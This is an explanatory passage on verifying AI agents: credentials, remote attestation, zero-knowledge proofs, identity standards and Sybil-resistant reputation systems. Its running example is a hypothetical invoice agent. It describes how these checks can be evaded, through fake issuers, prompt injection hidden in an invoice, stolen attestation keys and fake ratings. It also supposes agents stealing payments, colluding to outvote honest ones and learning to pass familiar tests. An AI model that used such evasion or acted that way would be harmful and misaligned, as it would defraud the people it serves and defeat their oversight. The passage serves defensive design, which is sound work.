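A credential is a file, so without the random number, any agent that had received Quillbrook's credential could copy it and present it as its own. Replaying an old reply from Quillbrook wouldn't work, because that reply would contain the wrong number.

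Hu and Rong note that a prompt can't create a valid credential from a third party. Such a credential is therefore an improvement on the claims in an agent card, and on the few words about a track record that influenced the models in Batra and colleagues' experiment.

#### Whose signature counts

Most of the difficulty is in checking the issuer. Quillbrook's operator could quickly set up an "International Institute of Invoice Agents" and have it certify Quillbrook, and both signatures would be valid. A real accounting body might also be careless, or depend on fees from the agents it certifies. Hu and Rong list compromised, negligent and captured issuers among the main weaknesses of credentials.

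The company could keep its own list of issuers, but it would have to maintain the list by hand for every trade and country. The OpenID Foundation group, in its reply to NIST, argues that such lists don't scale when agents from many organisations meet. It suggests OpenID Federation, in which a relying party (here, the orchestrator) chooses a few trust anchors, bodies whose keys it accepts directly. An anchor signs statements about other organisations, which may sign statements about others. The orchestrator accepts an issuer only if a chain of signatures links the issuer to one of those anchors. The statements can also limit what an issuer may certify, so an accounting body can be prevented from vouching for medical agents.

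This means the company doesn't have to judge each issuer, but relies on the anchor's judgement instead. The OpenID group expects large organisations to run their own anchors and smaller ones to adopt somebody else's. If most small companies adopt the same two or three anchors, a mistake at one of them would affect many companies.

The group also wants systems to refuse a connection when any of these checks fails. A system that quietly falls back on an old copy of a key will seem more reliable day to day, but an attacker who can make the check fail can bypass it.

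#### Withdrawing a credential

Issuers often revoke credentials with a status list. The issuer publishes a long string of bits, one for each credential, and changes a credential's bit from zero to one to revoke it. The orchestrator downloads the whole list, so the issuer can't see which agent the orchestrator is about to use.

But revocation takes time. Suppose the accounting body needs three days to investigate the first complaint against Quillbrook, and the orchestrator downloads the status list once a day. At 20 invoices a day, Quillbrook can handle another 80 before the revocation reaches the orchestrator.

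Credentials that expire after a day remove the need for a revocation list. But the accounting body then has to sign a new one every day, and unless it re-examines Quillbrook each time, the new credential is based on old evidence. Hu and Rong recommend combining short lifetimes with dependable revocation, several issuers, and a strong link between the credential and the agent's key.

A credential's scope also has to match the job, as with any inherited trust. The orchestrator can check this only if the credential lists exactly what the accounting body tested, which a "certified" badge doesn't.

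The credential belongs to whoever holds Quillbrook's key, even if the software using the key is no longer what the accounting body tested. The OpenID group notes that two agents with the same model can behave very differently if their instructions differ, and that current systems have no standard way to represent this. It warns that an attacker could reuse a trusted identity in an untrusted context.

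### Checking the software on a machine

Remote attestation is a way to find out what software a distant machine has loaded without relying on its owner's claims. The process is usually described using RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. In RFC 9334, the attester is the machine under examination, the verifier judges its evidence, and the relying party decides how to act on that judgment. The verifier also uses information from an endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the hardware, and from a reference value provider, which supplies the measurements of acceptable software.

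In the invoice example, the process could run as follows:

1. The orchestrator, as relying party, needs fresh evidence and sends Quillbrook's server a new random number.
2. The server measures its software. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all. Protected hardware signs the measurement together with the random number.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is the right one, and compares the measurement with the accepted values.
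4. The orchestrator receives the verdict and applies its own policy. It might open the payment folder only to version 3.2 or later.

The orchestrator's company can run the verifier itself or use an outside service. RFC 9334 also describes a variant in which the machine obtains a verdict and shows it to each relying party, like a passport. This saves work, but the relying party must check that the verdict is recent.

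A server loads many pieces of software in turn, and a dishonest one shouldn't be able to hide the piece that loaded before it. A common solution is a protected register that programs can add to but can't overwrite. Each new component updates the register by the rule

*R*ₙ = *H*(*R*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *m*ₙ),

where *H* is the hash function, *m*ₙ is the fingerprint of the new component and ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. A malicious program could add more entries, but it has no practical way to get back to the value the register would have had without it.

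The evidence also has to be tied to the connection. Otherwise Quillbrook's operator could answer challenges from a server running the measured software and send the invoices to a different machine. To prevent this, the measured software can create a key pair for the connection and include the public key in the signed evidence. The orchestrator then encrypts the invoices so that only that software can read them.

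#### After a model swap

Suppose Quillbrook's operator replaces the model on Monday night. On Tuesday the agent card still has a valid signature, and the accounting body's credential hasn't expired. But if the measurement includes the model's weight file, it no longer matches any of the values the verifier accepts. The orchestrator can then put Quillbrook on probation before it sends another invoice.

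The clearest advantage of attestation over the other signals is that it can reveal an update the operator hasn't announced. Without attestation, Hu and Rong's rule of resetting trust after a major update depends on the operator to announce the update.

The result depends on what the machine measured, though. Some changes leave no trace:

| Change on Monday night | Does the measurement change? |
|---|---|
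| The operator installs a new model, and the measurement includes the weights | Yes |
| The operator installs a new model, but the measurement covers only the program that loads it | No |
| Quillbrook calls a model through an outside service, and the service updates it under the same name | No |
| A supplier hides an instruction in an invoice | No |

The third row is probably the most important in practice, because many agents send text to an AI company's servers instead of running their own model. If Quillbrook does this, attestation of its server would show that an unaltered program sends each invoice to a certain address and requests a model by name, but it would show nothing about the machine at that address. The swap could therefore change every decision Quillbrook makes without changing the verifier's favourable verdict.

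Attestation could cover this case if the AI company also attested its machines. Quillbrook's program would check that evidence before sending an invoice, and the orchestrator could confirm that Quillbrook's program contained the check. But this needs the AI company's cooperation, which Quillbrook is too small a customer to demand.

In the last row, the machine is running the correct software. Prompt injection changes what a model does without changing the model, so the attacker doesn't need to alter anything the machine measures.

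A match also shows only that the software is on someone's list. The verifier can confirm that Quillbrook runs version 3.2, but if nobody has tested that version, the company still won't know whether it reads account numbers correctly. A mismatch doesn't prove wrongdoing, because a security fix changes the measurement just as a malicious edit does. Someone has to test each new version and add it to the list quickly, or legitimate agents will be locked out after they update.

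#### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation often relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps a program's data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter it. In 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on these protections, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which all used a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the other two teams said their equipment cost less than $1,000.

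WireTap recovered the secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign attestation evidence. TEE.fail did the same on machines with a newer type of memory, and it also affected AMD's protections and Nvidia's protected mode for AI chips. Someone with such a key can sign any measurement, including that of an approved program that isn't running. The random number in the challenge doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can sign that too.

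Intel and AMD replied that attacks that require physical access to the machine are outside these products' threat model, and AMD said it had no plans to release a fix. Their position is consistent, since they had never promised to stop an attacker who can open the server, and the attacks don't work over the internet.

How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the server. If Quillbrook rents a machine from a large cloud provider, its operator can't walk in and attach a device, but the company has to trust the provider's guards and staff. If the server is in the operator's own office, the person the attestation is supposed to constrain has physical access to it. Ordinary attestation evidence doesn't include the machine's location, so the company should establish that some other way before it lets the server release €50,000.

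### Proving that a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it. Applied to a model, it can show that particular weights produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights or requiring trusted hardware.

Quillbrook's operator first publishes a commitment *C* to the weights *W*, a value that fixes them without disclosing them. When the agent reads an invoice *x* and returns an answer *y*, the operator also sends a proof π. Anyone who has *C*, *x*, *y* and π can check that

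*y* = *f*(*W*, *x*), where *W* is the set of weights behind *C*.

This method covers two cases where attestation is weak. If the operator swaps the model, the new weights don't match *C*, so the operator can't produce a valid proof. The method would also work for a model behind an outside service, if the service generated the proofs.

Generating a proof also takes far more computation than running the model. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Newer methods may be considerably faster. Checking a proof takes much less computation than generating one, so most of the work falls on the agent's side.

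The company could reduce the cost by asking for proofs of only some answers, chosen at random after Quillbrook has returned them. If it asks about a share *q* of the jobs, and Quillbrook uses the wrong model on *k* of them, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

With *q* at 5%, the company has a 64% chance of catching an operator who uses a cheaper model on 20 invoices, but only a 5% chance of catching one who does it once. Spot checks are therefore a reasonable defence against repeated use of a cheaper model, but a poor one against a single large theft. For large payments, the company should demand the proof every time and wait for it before paying.

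Even a perfect proof shows only that the calculation was done correctly. The operator can still produce a valid proof if the committed model misreads a 7 as a 1, or if the invoice it reads is forged. Hu and Rong note that proofs require tasks that somebody can specify and check. "Extract the account number with this model" is such a task, but "pay only genuine invoices" isn't.

#### Proving permission

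Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that an agent has permission, which takes less computation because no model has to run inside the proof. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence of identity, authorisation and execution, and argues that none can replace another. It focuses on authorisation, where an agent would prove that a specific request satisfies a policy in a specific context while keeping some of the details private.

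Formally, the agent has a public statement *x* and private data *w*, and it proves that *x* and *w* satisfy a relation *R* without revealing *w*. In the invoice example, *x* could be a request to pay €4,000 to a certain account today, and *w* could be the company's confidential limit of €10,000. The bank would learn that the payment is within the limit but not what the limit is.

This evidence covers one request, whereas a delegated credential gives the agent a general permission within some bounds. An attacker who intercepted the evidence couldn't attach it to a different payment. The paper presents the idea as a hypothesis and uses an existing prototype to argue that it is feasible. The prototype doesn't prove what any model did, so it can't show that a permitted payment was the right one, and neither can a delegated credential.

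### Combining identity with evidence of conduct

If identity alone can't predict an agent's behaviour, a system can also observe what the agent does. Furno and Loia (2026) study a system that both authenticates requests and considers behavioural evidence, so an agent with a valid identity can still lose trust because of its conduct.

The behavioural evidence comes from authorised observers. An attacker therefore can't just create fifty new accounts, as they could on ERC-8004, but an authorised observer can still submit a false assessment. A rival of Quillbrook's with observer status could report a theft that never happened, and the report would pass every check on who sent it. The company could compare the report with its bank records if the alleged theft involved its own money, but it would have to rely on the observer for an incident at another company.

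### Standards in late 2026

Many documents about agent identity look official but have very different standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it appears on the IETF's website in the same format as a draft that later becomes a standard. A draft expires after six months unless somebody updates it. IETF working groups have agreed to develop some drafts, while others express only their authors' views.

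The A2A 1.0 specification is the main document for agent cards. Ghumare reports that its development continues within the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so it no longer depends on a single vendor. The signing procedure is settled, but each client still has to decide which signers to trust.

NIST is working on a guide. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, Booth and colleagues' concept paper of 5 February 2026 proposes a demonstration with commercially available technology, followed by practical advice based on the results. Companies may well adopt the guide, but it won't be a mandatory standard for agents.

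*From Implicit Trust to Continuous Verification*, a position paper on authorising agents, lists the OpenID Foundation's Authorization API 1.0 as final and the architecture from the IETF's WIMSE group as a working-group draft. The API covers how an application gets a decision from a separate service on whether to allow an action. WIMSE deals with identities for workloads, meaning running pieces of software. A draft among the papers of a 2026 IETF meeting of the group applies workload identity to AI agents.

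Individual drafts don't stay current for long. In *SD Agent*, Nandakumar and Jennings (2026) proposed a way for A2A agents to disclose only some of their details to each client. They published the latest version in March, but by September it was inactive and a new draft had replaced it. *Governed Individuation* (2026) cites another work in progress, a November 2025 draft by Jiang and Wang on attestation for communication between agents.

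Credentials have a more settled basis, since the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted version 2.0 of its data model for verifiable credentials in May 2025. Analysis of how people might attack credentials is less advanced. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a W3C group published its threat model for decentralised credentials as a draft note in January 2026.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
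| A2A 1.0 | Format and signing of agent cards | Published specification; signing is optional |
| W3C Verifiable Credentials 2.0 | Format of credentials | Adopted standard |
| OpenID Authorization API 1.0 | Requests for an access decision | Final specification |
| RFC 9334 | Roles in remote attestation | Published by the IETF for information, not as a standard |
| WIMSE architecture | Identities for running software | Working-group draft |
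| W3C threat model | Attacks on decentralised credentials | Draft note |
| Jiang and Wang's draft | Attestation between agents | Individual draft |
| Nandakumar and Jennings' *SD Agent* | Selective disclosure for A2A agents | Individual draft, replaced by another |
| NIST agent identity project | Identity and authorisation inside enterprises | Planned guide |

The finished documents mostly cover formats and procedures that were largely familiar before LLM agents. The OpenID group attributes many of the risks it sees to poor trust governance, such as improvised lists of approved parties and weak revocation, rather than to flaws in token formats or encryption. A company that wanted to hire Quillbrook today could check an auditor's signature with standard software, but it would still have to decide which auditors are competent to judge an invoice agent.

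## Reputation systems designed to resist manipulation

If the company can't find a competent auditor for Quillbrook, it could go back to relying on other clients' experience, provided that nobody can fake it. That depends on how well a reputation system can tell independent clients from invented ones, and the theory is fairly discouraging.

### Telling strangers apart

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two names belong to different parties. It can ask a trusted authority, run its own tests, or rely on what other participants report. Douceur argued that without an authority, the tests and reports are almost never enough.

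The only useful test is a task that one party couldn't do alone. For example, the directory that lists Quillbrook could send every client a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for one minute, and accept only answers that arrive within that minute. If Quillbrook's operator has 50 times the computing power of an ordinary client, it can still register 50 clients. All clients have to take the test at the same time. Otherwise, one ordinary computer could register any number of clients by taking it repeatedly under new names.

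Vouching has similar problems. Suppose the directory accepts any name that *q* accepted names vouch for. Once attackers hold *q* accepted names, they can vouch for as many more as they like. Even one weak attacker can get several names accepted if the honest participants run their tests at different times, because it can show a different name to each group of *q*. With 100 honest participants and *q* = 20, it gets five names accepted.

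A system without an authority can prevent Sybil identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test one another at the same time, and each new identity must be vouched for by more participants than there are dishonest ones. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system. They seem no more realistic for agents, whose operators range from students to cloud companies.

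This leaves two options. A system can rely on an authority, which may be implicit. Douceur notes, for example, that a system that identifies machines by internet address already relies on whoever allocates the addresses. Alternatively, a system can limit the total harm that fake identities can do, however many there are, without trying to count the parties.

### Why some participants need special treatment

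Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied functions that take a fixed network of ratings and give each participant a score. They call a function symmetric if only the pattern of ratings matters, so that swapping two participants' names simply swaps their scores. A plain average of stars is symmetric. They proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, which means that somebody can always gain by adding fake identities. (A function that gives everyone the same score is a trivial exception.)

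No symmetric reputation function, meaning one that looks only at the pattern of ratings, can prevent an operator from copying the best score. Suppose an agent called Fernhill has the highest score among 200 agents. The operator of another agent, Quillbrook, creates 200 new identities and has them rate each other exactly as the real agents do. One of the copies now has the same position in its network as Fernhill has in the original, so the function must give both the same score.

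The argument assumes that identities and the ratings between them are free to create, and that nobody knows anything about the participants beyond those ratings. A function can avoid the result by treating some participants differently from others. A relying agent can count only the trust that reaches other agents along paths starting from itself, or all agents can use the same few chosen participants as starting points. The copy of Fernhill then scores zero because no path leads to it from a starting point.

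Asymmetry alone doesn't make a reputation function Sybil-proof, but Cheng and Friedman describe conditions under which asymmetric functions are. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, propose stronger requirements for networks whose members do work for each other. In practice, if each company calculates reputation starting from itself, two companies will see different scores for Quillbrook, and the directory can no longer show a single 4.9 rating.

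Most directories will probably keep a public score anyway. Four fairly simple repairs can make one harder to manipulate.

### Ratings tied to a payment

A directory can require raters to have paid an agent before rating it. This stops them from rating agents they never hired, which nearly all ERC-8004 raters can currently do for a fraction of a cent.

Requiring a verified payment for each rating doesn't stop colluding parties from making real transactions. Quillbrook's operator can pay Quillbrook €50 from each of twenty wallets, and Quillbrook can send the money back. If the marketplace takes 2%, twenty verified five-star ratings cost €20. Giving more weight to larger payments doesn't help much, because the operator can send the same €1,000 around fifty times and show €50,000 of business for €1,000 in fees. A 20% fee would make this ten times as expensive, but it would also take a fifth of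 every legitimate payment.

A rival can also hire Quillbrook for one cheap job and leave a one-star review. An agent with a good record of paid jobs can still betray its next client. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) gives the example of a participant that stores another user's backup for a while and then throws it away.

The rule is fairly lenient toward newcomers, since one willing client is enough to start a record. But agents that work for free can't be rated at all, and a new agent may have to sell its first jobs at a loss.

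### Medians and trimmed means

A single rating of −155,000 can badly distort the average of 1,552 ratings but hardly moves their median, the middle rating when all of them are in order. As long as honest ratings outnumber false ones, the median stays within the range of the honest ratings.

False ratings can still move the median within the range of honest ratings. If ten clients rate Quillbrook 70 and eleven rate it 90, the median is 90, and two false zeros lower it to 70. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging, depends less on the middle rating. If it discards a fifth at each end, it removes all four false zeros among 24 ratings. With six false zeros among 26 ratings, it discards only five from each end, so one stays in the average.

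Neither method works when most of the ratings are false. If an agent has two honest ratings, which is the average for rated agents on Ethereum, three false ones are enough to change its median completely. New agents have the least protection. A directory could hide each score until it is based on, say, ten ratings, but new agents would then be invisible for longer.

A median can also hide rare but serious harm. If Quillbrook processes 95 invoices well and steals the money for five, its median rating is still perfect. These methods treat unusual reports as noise, including accurate reports of rare thefts, so a directory that uses them should show proven thefts separately.

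### One vote per principal

Suppose Quillbrook has ratings of 80 from twenty independent companies, and its operator adds fifty ratings of 100. The average rises to 94.3. If the directory instead averages each principal's ratings first, then averages across principals, the fifty ratings count as one and the score rises only to about 81.

To do this, the directory has to know which principal is behind each rater, so it needs some kind of authority, as Douceur's result implies. An attacker can respond by recruiting friends, borrowing identities or setting up companies. To raise the score from 80 to 90 with ratings of 100, the operator needs twenty principals. If a shell company costs €100 to register, the attack costs €2,000 instead of a few cents. That would deter someone who wants a few more small jobs, but probably not someone who hopes to divert €50,000.

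The cap is also unfair to some honest clients, because a company that has used Quillbrook ten thousand times gets the same weight as one that tried it once. New operators must prove their identity before they earn anything, which favours established firms over individuals and rules out anonymous work.

### Deposits

An agent can also put up a deposit, or stake, and forfeit it after proven misconduct. Let *G* be what it can steal, *D* the deposit and *q* the probability that somebody detects the theft and proves it. If the thief keeps the money either way, stealing doesn't pay on average when

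*D* > *G* / *q*.

For a theft of €50,000 and *q* = 0.8, the deposit must exceed €62,500. If Quillbrook works for ten such clients at once, it could rob all ten and lose the deposit only once, so *G* must include everything it could take before anyone reacts.

A large enough deposit can deter an operator who plans to leave the market next week, whereas a rating can't. But deposits do little against fake raters, because a star rating is an opinion and is hard to prove false. An attacker who puts down €100 for each of fifty fake clients ties up €5,000 and later gets it back, losing only about €17 in interest per month at an annual rate of 4%.

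Deposits also give attackers a new target. If the accuser receives the forfeited money, a dishonest client has a reason to invent a theft, and whoever judges the case becomes worth bribing. Of the four repairs, deposits burden newcomers the most. As with an entry fee, the burden falls mostly on small operators, although an honest agent gets its deposit back.

### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), use chosen starting nodes to rank participants in file-sharing networks. Each participant counts its good experiences with every other participant and subtracts the bad ones. It treats negative results as zero and scales the rest to add up to 1, so giving more ratings doesn't increase the total trust it can assign.

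Trust then spreads through the network. If *c*ᵢⱼ is the share of its trust that participant *i* gives to *j*, the scores *t* satisfy

*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *ap*ⱼ.

The last term makes the system asymmetric. At every step, a share *a* of all trust returns to the starting nodes, and *p*ⱼ is zero for every other node.

In an invented example, *a* is 0.2 and the only starting node is an auditor. The auditor divides its trust equally between two agents, Birch and Cedar. Birch gives all its trust back to the auditor, while Cedar gives half to the auditor and half to Quillbrook. Quillbrook trusts only the auditor if it is honest, but if it is dishonest, it can give all its trust to fake partners, which give it straight back.

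| | Honest Quillbrook | One fake partner | 1,000 fake partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Birch | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Cedar | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Quillbrook | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| All fake partners together | – | – (0.14) | 0.14 |

The first fake partner doubles Quillbrook's score and lifts it above Birch and Cedar, the two agents the auditor trusts directly. The other 999 don't raise it further. In general, the dishonest group's total score can't exceed 1/*a* times (here, five times) the trust that honest participants pass into it at each step. If Cedar withdrew its trust, the scores of Quillbrook and all its partners would fall to zero.

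EigenTrust thus removes the benefit of having many identities, but attackers can still gain by colluding. The choice of starting nodes also matters a great deal. If the returning 20% were split equally among all identities, the system would be symmetric again, and 1,000 fakes among 1,004 identities would receive nearly all of that 20%. A new agent has no score until an agent that already has trust has tried it.

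The scores are only relative, since they always add up to 1. An orchestrator can use them to choose between agents, but it can't work out from a score of 0.17 how much money it can safely risk.

### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) describes a protocol that measures trust as an amount of money. Each link from one agent to another has a capacity, which is the amount that trust along that link can support. A payment can go ahead only if paths with enough free capacity lead from the payer to the payee.

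In their example, honest agents have two links into a hostile group, each with a capacity of 10. Every path from an honest payer to a hostile payee has to use one of these links, so the honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any time. This limit stays the same even if the attacker adds identities behind the links or raises the capacities between its own identities to 1,000.

A payment of 5 from agent E to agent C, along a path through agent B, works as follows:

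1. A program outside the blockchain finds the path. E doesn't have to trust this program, because the AgentValve contract checks the path itself.
2. The contract reserves 5 units on the link from E to B and 5 on the link from B to C, and sends the money directly from E to C. Nobody else can use the reserved capacity in the meantime.
3. E reports on the result. After positive feedback, the contract frees the reserved capacity and adds 5 to a direct link from E to C. After neutral feedback, it only frees the capacity. After negative feedback, it permanently removes 5 units from both links.
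4. If E reports nothing before a deadline, anyone can have the contract treat the feedback as neutral.

AgentValve limits how much honest agents can lose before the links to a cheat run out, but E doesn't get its money back if C cheats.

#### How the limit grows

A new provider can pay a non-refundable fee to get an equal amount of capacity from a TrustRoot, one of the starting nodes that the designers assume to be honest. An attacker who pays €100 this way can steal about €100, so the attack makes little or no profit. The fee also lets honest newcomers join, although the TrustRoot has a limited budget for such links.

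After that, the provider's capacity grows with its record. Positive feedback on a payment adds the same amount to the direct link, so a client who has paid Quillbrook €5,000 over the years, always with positive feedback, has opened a link of €5,000. Quillbrook can then take €5,000 in a single payment and deliver nothing. A provider can therefore still build a record in order to betray it, but the amount it can steal is roughly in proportion to its earlier honest business, a limit that a 4.9 rating does not impose.

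AgentValve counts the money that a client pays to a provider, so it would not fully protect the invoice company. If Quillbrook charged €20 for its work and diverted a supplier payment of €50,000, the capacity of the link would limit only the €20. The invoice company would still need to limit what Quillbrook can do with the company's bank account.

#### Attacks by buyers

An attacker can also pose as a buyer, route payments through honest agents and leave negative feedback to destroy the trust between them. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the number of links in a payment path. With a cap of five, the attacker needs one link to enter the honest part of the network, which leaves at most four between honest agents. The entry link exists only because the attacker earlier paid an honest agent and gave positive feedback. Attackers can therefore destroy trust worth at most four times what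 they have paid honest agents. Zhang and colleagues reduce this factor to three with a more careful count.

These are gross payments. An attacker who pays an honest agent €100 gets €100 worth of work, or perhaps a refund, so the net cost of the attack can be much less than €100. An attacker can also reserve capacity, let the deadline pass and reserve it again, which blocks honest payments without destroying anything. Zhang and colleagues leave this attack to future work.

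#### Tests and costs

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a local copy of Ethereum's software. To get a realistic network, they took payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents from January to August 2026 and treated each one as if the payer had been satisfied. They then marked parts of the network as hostile and added up to 10,000 synthetic Sybil identities. The money at risk grew 10,000-fold under two simple policies that counted positive feedback or its value, but didn't grow under AgentValve.

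The tests confirm that the software produces the result the mathematics already guaranteed. They don't show how easily a real attacker could persuade honest agents to open links, because they held those links fixed.

Admitting a payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at the Ethereum prices in the paper, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. In the data, 87% of payments were between parties that had dealt with each other before, so direct links could become common. Admitting a payment that needs eight separate paths of eight links each would cost about $0.67 to $3.36. None of these figures includes the cost of the later feedback.

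The bigger problem may be that honest payments fail. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments, each of at most about $12, between owners connected by some path. With up to four paths of six links each, only 41% succeeded. Another 44% were impossible at any path length because the links were too small. Under 2% of all pairs in this network are connected at all. TrustRoots would add links, and nearly all payments succeeded in larger, denser artificial networks if paths could have eight links. But increasing the path length from five links to eight raises the factor for destructive buyers from four to seven.

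A sparse network is also fragile. In a separate test, removing the single most important link disconnected 12% of the connected pairs, while removing a random link disconnected 0.3% on average. An attacker who can destroy only a little trust might therefore do a lot of harm by targeting the most important links.

#### Honest roots and honest feedback

The proof assumes that the TrustRoots are honest. A new buyer can make its first payment through a TrustRoot without any link of its own, so a dishonest TrustRoot could steer new buyers to hostile providers outside the limit. Somebody has to choose the TrustRoots when the system starts, and that person is the authority in Douceur's terms.

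The limit also depends on clients noticing fraud and reporting it before the feedback deadline. It caps the money at risk at any one moment, but not the total loss over time. Suppose the two links of 10 lead to a provider whose fraud takes a month to discover, while the deadline for feedback is a week. The contract frees the capacity every week, so the provider can take 20 each time. A longer deadline would help, but it would also lock up the capacity used by honest payments for longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest different deadlines for different services, which seems sensible, but they haven't designed them.

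### Three other designs

AgentValve reduces an agent's whole record to capacities, so it can't distinguish a good bookkeeper from a good translator. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record for each kind of work. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines an agent's record with a check of its current answer. Hood's draft for AGTP, a proposed agent protocol, specifies how to sign and date a reputation score but not how to calculate it.

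| Design | What it produces | What it takes for granted | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentValve | A limit on the money at risk | Honest starting nodes, and clients who report fraud in time | A prototype with simulated attackers |
| AgentReputation | A record for each kind of work | Competent and independent verifiers | None |
| MiniRep | A weight for each agent's answer | A correct list of which agents share a model | Stored answers to three sets of 100 tasks |
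| AGTP draft | A signed, dated score | An honest issuer | None reported |

#### AgentReputation

Chishti and colleagues give an example in which two software agents could audit a financial program that handles $10 million. The first has fixed bugs in 500 tasks with a 92% success rate, which automated tests confirmed. The second has only 50 such tasks, but it has also done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, which human experts checked. An overall score would favour the first agent. AgentReputation ignores the bug fixes and uses only each agent's "card" for security audits. The first agent's card has ten tasks, which automated scanners checked, so AgentReputation chooses the second.

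Each entry on a card records the agent, the task, the method of checking, the strength of that method, the result, the time and any later dispute. Methods are ranked by strength, with automated code analysis at the bottom, running tests above it and hostile review by experts at the top. A policy engine uses the cards to decide which agent gets a job, how much access it gets, how large a deposit it needs and how closely to check its work.

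For the invoice company, this would separate Quillbrook's record of reading invoices from its record of releasing payments. But cards also split a small amount of evidence into even smaller samples. An 85% success rate over 30 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 95%, which is a wide range when $10 million is at stake. An agent also starts without a record in every new kind of work, and a card with three entries is easier to manipulate than a record with 500.

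AgentReputation is a proposal without an implementation, and Chishti and colleagues list many unsolved problems. Nobody has a standard way to measure the strength of a check. Agents can learn to pass familiar tests without doing good work. An agent and its verifier can also collude, which would put a false result in the most trusted category. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning verifiers at random and having others repeat important checks.

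#### MiniRep

MiniRep is for groups of agents that answer the same question. Suppose ten agents have to find the centre of a circle. Seven give the right answer, and three dishonest agents with excellent records agree on a wrong one. If the system weights votes by past performance, giving each dishonest agent a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 2, the wrong answer wins by 15 to 14.

To prevent this, MiniRep adjusts each agent's weight before the vote, based on how well its answer agrees with the others, a small language model's assessment of it, and whether the response shows signs of manipulation. It also caps the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, since their answers aren't independent. After the vote, it updates the agents' records for the next question.

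The tests used ten agents, three of them dishonest, and seven kinds of attack. The researchers compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including the beta score and EigenTrust:

| Task | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
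| Labelling emotions (all labels correct) | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |

MiniRep's only clear improvement was in maths, where it led by about 7.5 percentage points with or without an attack. This suggests that the lead comes mostly from judging the current answers better, and less from resisting attackers. On programming tasks where the dishonest agents first built a good record, MiniRep beat the best other method in five of eight conditions, but only by one to three tasks out of 100.

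The tests ran every method on the same stored answers, and the agents never debated, so the results don't show whether a dishonest agent could persuade the others. The cap also needs a correct list of which agents share a model. An operator could avoid it by lying about the model, much as a client can avoid a per-principal cap by borrowing an identity. Still, MiniRep has an advantage over a pure reputation score because it checks an agent's current answer before relying on its past record.

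#### Signed and dated scores in AGTP

Hood's draft lets each issuer use its own formula, so different issuers can score the same agent differently. The draft standardises only the result, a number from 0 to 1 with a date and the issuer's signature. An issuer can also publish the score's components, such as the agent's past behaviour and the strength of its identity checks.

The draft recommends a maximum age for a score based on the agent's action: a day for reading information, five minutes for changing something outside the agent, and 30 seconds for a purchase. But it calls for issuers to refresh the scores of agents that make purchases only every five minutes. A score refreshed exactly that often would be recent enough for a purchase just 10% of the time. More frequent updates would fix the mismatch, though it is hard to see what an issuer could learn about Quillbrook every 30 seconds.

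New agents should start with a score between 0.4 and 0.6. This disadvantages newcomers less than EigenTrust's starting score of zero, but it makes whitewashing attractive to any agent whose score has fallen below 0.4. A dishonest or hacked issuer can give any agent any score. Hood acknowledges that the protocol can't prevent this and suggests consulting several issuers and recording scores in a public log.

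### What portable reputation should carry

Quillbrook may have worked for years in one marketplace and be unknown in another. If agents could carry their records between marketplaces, honest ones would less often have to start from nothing, and would lose more by abandoning a good reputation. But a rating of 4.9 alone is of little use in a new marketplace. The near-zero correlation between agents' ERC-8004 scores on two blockchains suggests that an agent's score in one place can be a poor predictor of its score in another.

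A more useful record might look like this:

- Agent: Quillbrook's public key, and the version of its software that did the work
- Evidence: 412 invoices, of which 409 were correct, with a reference number for each job
- Context: reading supplier invoices under €1,000, without permission to pay them
- Checking: the client compared every account number with its bank statement
- Dates: jobs from March to August 2026, signed on 2 September
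- Issuer: the client's name and key, and a statement that it has no financial tie to Quillbrook

An orchestrator could calculate its own score from this record instead of accepting somebody else's. It would also see that the record doesn't cover payments of €50,000 or jobs after August. If two issuers each report 200 jobs, the orchestrator can use the reference numbers to check whether they are the same 200 and avoid counting them twice.

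The statement about financial ties could be false, and a colluding client can sign a detailed record of jobs that never happened. The orchestrator therefore needs an independent reason to trust the issuer, such as a path from a starting node it has chosen.

Detailed evidence can also expose clients' business. Chishti and colleagues propose keeping the bulky records off the blockchain and publishing only cryptographic commitments to them. The commitments protect the records from tampering, but a verifier still needs access to the originals or a proof about them.

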